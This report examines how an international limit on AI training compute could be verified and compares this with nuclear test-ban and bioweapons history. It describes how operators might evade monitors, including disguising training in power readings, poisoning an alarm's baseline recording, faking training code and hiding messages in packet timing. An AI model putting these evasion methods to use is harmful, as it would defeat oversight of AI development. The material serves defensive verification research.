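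Short segments are also easier to check than whole runs. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid models. If a verifier trained a second model from scratch and it didn't match the first, they could not tell whether the cause was a false declaration or ordinary variation. Repeating a few training steps from a known snapshot with known data should give almost the same result every time.

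### How many segments to check

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false, and the verifier re-runs *n* of them chosen at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − *f* of being honest, so the chance that all *n* are honest is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs 60 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. For a run with 10,000 segments, 60 is only 0.6% of the work. The sample needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so random checks suit very large runs.

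The formula assumes that the developer hands over all the fingerprints before learning which segments the verifier will check, and that the verifier picks those segments at random. It also assumes that a false segment always fails when re-run and an honest one always passes. If a false segment failed only 80% of the time, the chance of catching the developer would fall from 95% to 91%, which the verifier could make up with a few more checks. False alarms do more damage. If an honest segment failed 1% of the time, an honest developer would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks.

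Random checks are also poor at catching rare false segments. A developer could take records of two different training runs and present them as one, so that only the segment where they join is false. If one segment in 10,000 is false, re-running 60 at random gives a 0.6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues instead recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

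Re-running the training would not expose every trick. A developer could write "training" code that simply copies out finished weights hidden in the data, and re-running that code would produce the declared result. To prevent this, the verifier could require normal training code, which changes the weights only through a simple calculation based on the model's errors. It could also require the data to be in random order, which would break up any hidden sequence, and check that each snapshot fits the most recent data unusually well, as real models do.

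Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A fixed random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. The verifier would then need other ways to show that nobody had planted anything in the data.

### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of a sum can change the answer. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 makes no difference. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that can vary with the type of chip and the software. *DiFR* (2025) notes that when a model is answering users, the order can also vary with how busy the server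 is.

A verifier can accept small differences between runs, but too generous a tolerance could let cheating go undetected, and too strict a tolerance would fail honest developers. Baker and colleagues say some experiments suggest that the differences between honest runs are small compared with the signs of cheating.

Another response is to remove the differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a model whose training anyone can replay down to the last bit on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. Their software makes every machine add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. It also keeps the data in the same order however many machines share the work. They published a snapshot for every 100 training steps, along with the data and code, so that volunteers can each check a few steps.

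This largely meets the assumption that honest segments always pass, but at a small scale. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, while Z.AI's model of November 2026 has 750 billion. The fixed order also slows training somewhat, and a developer would have to adopt the software before training. *Hawkeye* (2026) removes that requirement by imitating a given chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. In every test, it exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, as long as the verifier knew which chip had done the original work.

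### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Re-running declared training can show that it took place, but the same chips may also have done other work. A verifier therefore has to compare the work a site declared with the work its chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

A site that runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, and it might declare work totaling 8 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, an H100 could do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If a well-run site achieves 40% of that, the declared work needed 5.6 million chip-hours. The 1.6 million chip-hours unaccounted for would be enough for a secret training run of more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the draft treaty's limit.

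But the operator may have been inefficient. At 31% of full speed, the declared work would have taken the whole month. Chips use from below 1% to around 90% of their capacity, depending on the work, so a verifier who assumes high efficiency will accuse many honest operators. Baker and colleagues suggest helping inefficient operators reach the assumed level, perhaps with compensation.

Power meters offer a separate estimate of the work done, since every operation uses energy. The verifier can attach them outside the chips, where the operator's software can't alter the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out. The uncertainty arises because the energy an operation uses varies with the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator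 controls. An operator could do the declared work with unusually little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

In measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. With the tightest restrictions on the operator, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059. If that ratio applied to 100,000 H100s, the meter could not exclude about 5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations over 100 days, or 50 times the draft treaty's limit. This is an upper bound, and an operator might be able to hide far less.

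### Recognising training from its power use

Power meters may be better at showing what kind of work a site is doing than how much. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving users produces a more irregular pattern.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of eight disguises, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train an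 equally good model. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm of power use would also trigger it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, though from a single H200 chip running a small model. A sensor recorded the chip's current during permitted work, and software then raised an alarm when the current differed from that record. The software caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

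One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the rate in the test were typical, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a working system would need a far lower rate or some way to combine the readings. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the test, ordinary non-AI computing triggered the alarm almost continuously.

The recording of permitted work is an even bigger weakness, because the operator's chips have to produce it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour recording used to set the alarm level, the system stopped detecting one disguised run entirely. It showed no sign of a fault and still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, repeat it on several days and test the system with training that closely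 resembles permitted work.

### Watching the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, where a data centre connects to the outside world. The taps would send the verifier only fingerprints of the traffic. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator could confirm that no secrets were leaking.

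The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random and demand the original data, which the operator would load into a secure facility for checking. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device would also rewrite the technical labels on each packet of data and adjust the packet's timing, because an operator could use either to send out a hidden message.

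These taps would make it hard to get a secretly trained model, or its answers, out of the building, but they would not stop the training itself. Guards would also have to search people as they left, since a large model's weights fit on a portable drive. The device exists only as a design, though its inventors expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

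Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version that samples the traffic between the chips themselves. The samples could in principle reveal exactly what the chips were doing, but nobody knows how to use them to prove that a cluster ran only the declared code. The strongest taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that links the chips.

A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data. Large-scale training would be much slower, because the groups would have to exchange updates to the whole model. At two bytes per weight, one full update to a model with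 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes. The method needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, but developers are finding ways to train with less communication.

### Evidence from chips and from people

A chip could also provide the evidence itself through attestation. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, would prevent an operator from switching the certificates off. Attestation would give the verifier the clearest view of what the chip did.

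Using the chips themselves to check what they are used for would also mean trusting hardware that a hostile government controls and can take apart. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken security features from leading chipmakers. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some designs also make a chip refuse unapproved work, which raises the same fears about remote shutdown as the kill switches Congress debated.

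An intermediate option is to attach a separate security processor to an existing AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Researchers call one family of these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Its designers could focus on security without slowing down the AI chip.

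People may notice violations that monitoring devices miss. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A government secretly training a similar model would have to keep many engineers quiet, as well as the people who built and maintained the site. Inspectors could interview staff regularly and offer protection and rewards to those who report violations. This works less well if the government uses a small, closely watched team, or if AI systems take over most of the engineering.

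### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group all these methods into six "layers". Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | Readiness | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Basic versions exist but are probably breakable | Designing secure features and getting chipmakers to adopt them |
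| Network taps | Some versions could fit existing chips | Proving from the traffic that only declared work ran |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Could fit existing chips; secure sites for the analysis still needed | Detecting code and data that fake a training run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start with little preparation | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Staff interviews | Could start with little preparation | Accomplices may lie well |
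| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers are not fully independent. The three technical layers all need secure computers to analyse the evidence, so a flaw in those computers could affect all three. The three layers that could start soonest depend on people coming forward, and nobody can predict how often they would.

In estimates published in November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in to count chips and install cameras. They estimated that one FlexHEG design would take less than two years to develop and test, after which technicians could fit it to existing chips, and that most of the other methods need years of research. Funding for the work has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in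 2024 and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms of all kinds.

Giving inspectors more access can partly make up for limited monitoring technology. An inspector who can enter a building at any time and see the code needs fewer sophisticated sensors. But a government that would accept a sealed power meter may refuse to let a rival's inspectors read its most valuable software.

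### Proving compliance without revealing the model

A model can be very expensive to train and is easy to copy, so developers have good reason to keep verifiers away from it. The verifier, meanwhile, worries that a test on the developer's own computers may be rigged. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides secure. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, so it would know that the test had run properly. The developer would control the room, block radio signals, search everyone who left and limit what the machines could send out.

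If each re-run segment produced only the word "pass" or "fail", 60 checks would reveal at most 60 bits, while the weights of a 750-gigabyte model contain 6 trillion bits. The developer could also read the verifier's program beforehand to make sure it did nothing else. Publishing the program would hardly weaken this kind of test, because only the choice of segments needs to be secret until the developer has handed over the fingerprints.

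Requiring safety tests as well would make it harder for the agreement to satisfy both sides. If developers saw the test questions in advance, they could train their models to pass, but they might fear that hidden questions were designed to extract secrets.

The two sides also have to trust the chips in the cluster, but Chinese and American verifiers might not want to rely on each other's chips. Exact replay on different types of hardware, as in OPEN-1B, would help because each side could repeat the work on a chip it trusted and compare the results.

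Confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips, is meant to achieve the same thing without a special room. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only a program that both sides have approved. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It may be good enough between companies that broadly trust each other, but a determined government with the chip in its own laboratory could probably defeat the current versions.

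### Following chips from the factory

All these checks apply only to chips the verifier knows about. The best place to start tracking new chips is the factory, because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore record each chip as it was made, tested and packaged, then follow it to a monitored data centre.

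Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of visiting every chip. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing, whether the register listed 100,000 chips or 10 million. Inspectors would have to test each sampled chip electronically to rule out replicas like those in the Super Micro case. Location pings could cover the other chips between visits.

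Koopmanschap and Barten consider this task solvable today because governments could, as a last resort, stop production at the few factories involved. They say the same about monitored data centres, where the power could be cut. Both measures are technically sound, but they depend on the government that controls the factory or data centre being willing to shut it down. A country that had decided to break the agreement would not turn off its own data centre, though inspectors would see the refusal and could report it.

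### Finding hidden data centres

Unregistered chips are the hardest part of the problem. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres accounts for only 15% of them, but the catalogue covers only sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, and a government could find many more.

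Ownership records account for more chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know a chip's owner can ask which building it is in, which ownership records don't show.

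Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts, all of which becomes heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have rows of cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

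The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from a single public analysis, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do much better. But the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government that tried hard might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

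A country hiding AI chips might put them in a mine, where engineers could disguise the digging as ordinary construction and reach the machines for repairs. The sea is a less likely choice. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden underwater site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically possible. But satellites would have a good chance of spotting its construction, and underwater microphones or drones might find it later. Few companies have built anything similar, so the project would also involve specialists who might reveal it.

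Electricity records have the same limits as satellite images. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, although factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. A 100-kilowatt load is hard to distinguish from the loads of millions of ordinary businesses. A hidden site could also generate its own power.

### Why a lower limit makes hidden sites the weak point

How much this matters depends on where the agreement sets the limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed thresholds for a ban, assuming it runs its H100s at 40% of full speed.

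| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 800 years |

If training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP were banned, a verifier could almost ignore sites too small for satellites to find, unless somebody linked many of them together. But the chips in a single shipping container could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a year.

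The limit would probably have to fall over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train an equally capable model, so a fixed limit would gradually permit more dangerous models. Better chips also fit the same compute into a smaller building.

A lower limit means more work for the other two tasks, but the same methods still apply. Inspectors need to check about 300 registered chips to notice that 1% are missing, and about 3,000 to notice that 0.1% are missing. They can sample from the list of registered chips, but nobody has a list of hidden data centres. If the limit falls tenfold, the smallest sites that matter are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to search. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might report them.

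For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. But tracking works only for chips that are registered when new or found later. If governments wait for a treaty before starting a register, they will have to search for every chip made in the meantime. They could start one now without deciding on a training limit, and it would also help them enforce existing export controls.

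## The nuclear test ban: monitoring developed before the treaty

Governments have worked on ways to verify a restriction before agreeing to it, most notably with nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began designing a detection system in 1958, and countries adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. The detection system works well, but the treaty is still not in force.

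### The control posts proposed in 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had alarmed the public, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the United States wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but in May 1958 he agreed to let them meet.

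The Conference of Experts brought scientists from eight countries to Geneva that July and August. They found tests in the air and the oceans fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground test might release no debris, so they would have to detect it from seismic waves alone, vibrations that earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one such test, an American explosion called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT.

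The experts relied on "first motion" to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how this test determined the size of the network. American scientists wanted five stations to record a clear first motion from each event, and calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

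The Soviet side also suggested relying on existing earthquake stations. Western experts refused because a country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own instruments.

The agreed system still left many events unexplained. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville expected as many as 100 inspection requests a year. Inspectors would look for recent tunnels and other signs of a test, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The experts had settled much of an evidence standard, including the instruments, the size of explosion and the share of events to identify, but not who would order an inspection. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviet Union wanted each case decided by a commission in which each member had a veto.

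### The same data, read two ways

The United States held more underground tests in October 1958. In January 1959 its negotiators announced that the Geneva system would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons rather than five. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. This method became known as decoupling.

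Soviet and American scientists met again at the end of 1959 to discuss the new results. Barth's account shows how far apart they were.

| | Soviet scientists | American scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons | *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* | *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 4.2 | 3.65 |
| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 3,000 | 25,000 |
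| Effect of a large cavity | At first, none or even a stronger signal | Up to 300 times weaker |

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that, so the scientists disagreed most about the small explosions that were hardest to identify. They also disagreed about which measurements to include. Barth found that every scientist's position matched their nationality, even though the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. But the records contain no evidence that either side argued in bad faith, and the data were thin enough for honest experts to reach opposite conclusions.

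Later evidence showed that the American estimates were too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, the figure was about zero. Decoupling also proved difficult. One American project planned to spend $3.2 million on a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though the work did not have to be kept secret.

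The Soviet position was also flawed. In 1960 Soviet negotiators proposed ruling out inspections of any event more than 60 km deep and limiting each inspection to 200 square kilometres around the estimated location. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres underground. Seismologists estimated its depth at 130 km, and the true site lay outside the area that inspectors could have searched. The Soviet rules would therefore have classified a nuclear explosion as an earthquake. A standard agreed in 1960 would have needed a way to change as the science improved.

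### Inspection quotas and the 1963 treaty

The United States then proposed about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its figure to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would still accept only two or three.

Suppose 12 unidentified events occurred in the Soviet Union each year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 25% chance of reaching the test site, and eight would have a 67% chance. If four of the 12 events were tests, three inspections would have a 75% chance of reaching at least one. Inspectors might still find nothing at the site, but a small quota of inspections could have deterred a country that needed several tests to develop a weapon.

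In July 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The treaty contained no verification provisions because each government trusted its own sensors to detect tests in those environments. Testing moved underground, where six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades, or about one a week.

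Doubts about detection only partly explain this outcome. Poor monitoring gave opponents of a comprehensive ban a good argument, but some of them would have opposed it anyway. America's military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty on condition that an extensive underground testing programme continued. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the Soviet Union had agreed to enough inspections.

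### How a seismic record gives place, size and type

The dispute led the US government to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, according to Barth. The money helped build a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. The network and the frequent underground tests gave seismologists much better data.

Seismologists locate an event from its P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. The waves reach more distant stations later, so analysts look for the place and time that best fit all the arrivals. Ping checks on AI chips also depend on timing, but a chip's owner can delay its replies, which nobody can do to the waves from an explosion.

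Analysts calculate an explosion's magnitude from the strength of its seismic waves. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large. Analysts then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula that depends on the rock at the test site. Magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about ten kilotons at the American test site in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

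To identify the type of event, analysts start with its location. They can identify 90% of events with a magnitude of at least 4.5 as earthquakes because these happen more than 30 km underground or more than 25 km out to sea. For the rest, they compare the P-waves with the slower waves that spread along the surface. An earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as those of an explosion with P-waves of the same size. This comparison replaced an earlier test based on whether the ground first moved up or down, which proved very unreliable because background noise often hides that first motion.

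By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The Geneva network was never built, but Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have been about ten times as sensitive as that standard required. Governments took nearly three more decades to adopt a comprehensive ban.

### Three trials before the treaty

Sweden proposed an international group to study verification so that technical work could continue during the political deadlock (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). The resulting Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, worked in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. Its members needed to agree only on how to detect explosions, not on whether a ban was desirable.

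The group tested its ideas in three international trials. In 1984 participating countries exchanged measurements taken from their seismic recordings. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves, so that analysts elsewhere could check the measurements. In the third trial, which began in 1995, many countries sent continuous data to a single centre. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper on the plans for that trial, called it an "operationally realistic" test of collecting and processing data quickly.

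Treaty negotiations had begun in January 1994, so the third trial ran alongside them. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian seismic research centre NORSAR, drew lessons for the permanent network before the negotiations had finished. The negotiators could adopt a system that scientists had tried out, whereas those of 1958 had only a design based on a single explosion.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

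In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure yields.

Differences in rock help explain why. Under the formula for the Kazakhstan site, a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who mistakenly used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

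In 1987 senior American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva and proposed comparing their methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The United States exploded a device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured the yields on site with their own equipment. The results helped the two governments agree on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

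This is good evidence that a joint experiment can settle a technical dispute. But relations between the two countries had improved greatly since Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the Soviet Union would probably not have let American scientists into its test site otherwise.

### The 1996 treaty and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Geneva negotiations ended in August 1996 without the required consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

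The treaty organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, a network designed to have about 300 sensor stations. They include 170 seismic stations, 50 that send data continuously and 120 that send it on request. Others detect sound waves in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. The organisation spent about $100 million on verification in 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

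The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. This is strong evidence that the network can detect explosions in a country that never signed the treaty and did not help with the monitoring. It is weaker evidence that the network can detect hidden tests, because North Korea announced these tests and apparently made little effort to disguise them.

A much smaller event, with a magnitude of about 2.75, led to a dispute in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. NDTV reported that a US official said China had used decoupling, the method scientists had argued about in 1959, to hide the test. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its sensors had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. But its network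 can identify nuclear tests only above about 500 tonnes of TNT, and these events were far smaller.

The formulas for the Soviet and American sites would put a magnitude of 2.75 at roughly 5 to 36 tonnes, though seismologists derived them from much larger tests. If a cavity had reduced the apparent yield tenfold, the true yield would have been 54 to 360 tonnes, still below the limit. China denied the accusation, and its ambassador cited an earlier CTBTO statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The network can't identify tests this small, so that statement does not clear China, and the two small tremors are not enough to show that it broke the ban.

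An inspection might have provided better evidence, but the CTBTO can order one only once the treaty is in force, and all 44 countries named in the treaty must ratify it first. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (CTBTO, 2026), but it is not one of the 44. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the United States, Russia and China all remain outside it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025.

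Good monitoring did not bring the test ban treaty into force. It may have helped sustain an informal halt to testing, as only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But governments had other reasons to stop, including cost, diplomatic pressure and the data they had from earlier tests.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

With biological weapons, governments agreed on the restriction first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but does not provide for inspectors or monitoring. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

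The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Members of the convention later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspection system.

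Comparing the two treaties is not a fair test of whether verification should come first, because biological weapons are much harder to detect than nuclear tests. The equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines, and no sensor in another country can detect a working fermenter. If governments had insisted on reliable monitoring first, they might still have no convention today. But the Soviet programme shows how long a violation can continue when nobody has a right to inspect.

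### How far the comparison with AI compute holds

Baker, who did most of the 2023 study as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on large training runs. The study concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Part of that preparation, developing secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, is still unfinished.

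AI compute gives off far fewer useful signals than a nuclear test. Seismic waves from an underground explosion cross borders whether or not the tester cooperates. A large data centre's heat and power use may reveal that it exists, but not which model it is training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for predicting harm. This argument is more convincing for what a model might do than for compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Experts can also disagree about physical measurements, as they did in the 1959 talks.

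AI is also changing much faster. A one-kiloton explosion produces much the same waves today as in 1958, so seismologists could spend decades learning to recognise them. If training compute kept doubling every six months, a standard that took three years to agree on would apply to training runs using 64 times as much compute as those its designers had studied.

Civilian use also makes violations harder to prove for AI chips than for nuclear tests. Nuclear explosions have almost no civilian purpose, so detecting one is nearly enough to prove a violation, but AI chips mostly do lawful work. Nuclear energy is a closer comparison, because the same material can fuel a reactor or a bomb. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles this by defining how much missing material matters, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and aiming for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion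 of the most sensitive material. It sets inspection intervals of one, three or 12 months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

These rules are much more precise than anything BIS has published for AI chips, but they originally covered only sites that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited. Governments discovered this after the 1991 Gulf War and then gave the IAEA wider powers. A register of AI chips could fail in the same way if inspectors checked only registered data centres.

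The number of parties could make an AI agreement easier or harder. Three governments negotiated the 1963 treaty, and few countries could build a nuclear weapon. Millions of AI chips belong to companies in many countries, and a low training limit would apply to many of them. But Baker points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the uranium supply chain, so an agreement among the few countries that host chipmakers could cover most new chips, though not existing ones.

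The United States and China could hold an AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment without first agreeing on a training limit. Each would run declared work in one of its own data centres and, on some days, secretly add a second training run. Inspectors from the other country would use their own power meters and network taps to try to identify those days. Both governments would then have error rates measured in real data centres, whereas researchers currently estimate those rates from simulations and single chips.

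## The case for and against setting evidence standards first

Scientists could detect most nuclear tests decades before governments adopted a comprehensive ban. With AI, governments have mostly imposed restrictions first and are still working out how to verify compliance. Evidence can come "first" in three senses, and the table has a column for each. Before a restriction is adopted, there may be a working verification method, a written evidence standard, or evidence that the chips, models or weapons have done harm or are likely to.

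| Case | Restriction | Evidence available | Method first? | Written standard first? | Evidence of harm first? | Result by 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | Advanced chip sales to China, since 2022 | Company papers, audits, some visits | Partly; allegedly fooled by replicas | Only general legal tests | Not required | One guilty plea, no trial, Megaspeed on the Entity List |
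| Location by signal timing | None yet | Signed, timed replies from chips | Yes, but error rates unknown | No | Smuggling cases only | Mostly voluntary use |
| Chip Security Act | Exports without a way to detect diversion | Pings, audits, written confirmations | Partly | No; the duty and date come first | Smuggling cases only | In the final defence bill, not yet law |
| Remote access rule | Chips for large rentals to Chinese companies | Ownership papers, contracts, meters | Partly | No | Not required | In force since 19 November |
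| Conditional licences | Chip sales that do not meet set conditions | Laboratory tests, certifications, audits | For the chips, but hardly for their use | Mostly, without error rates | Not required | 879,000 chips approved for China, few delivered |
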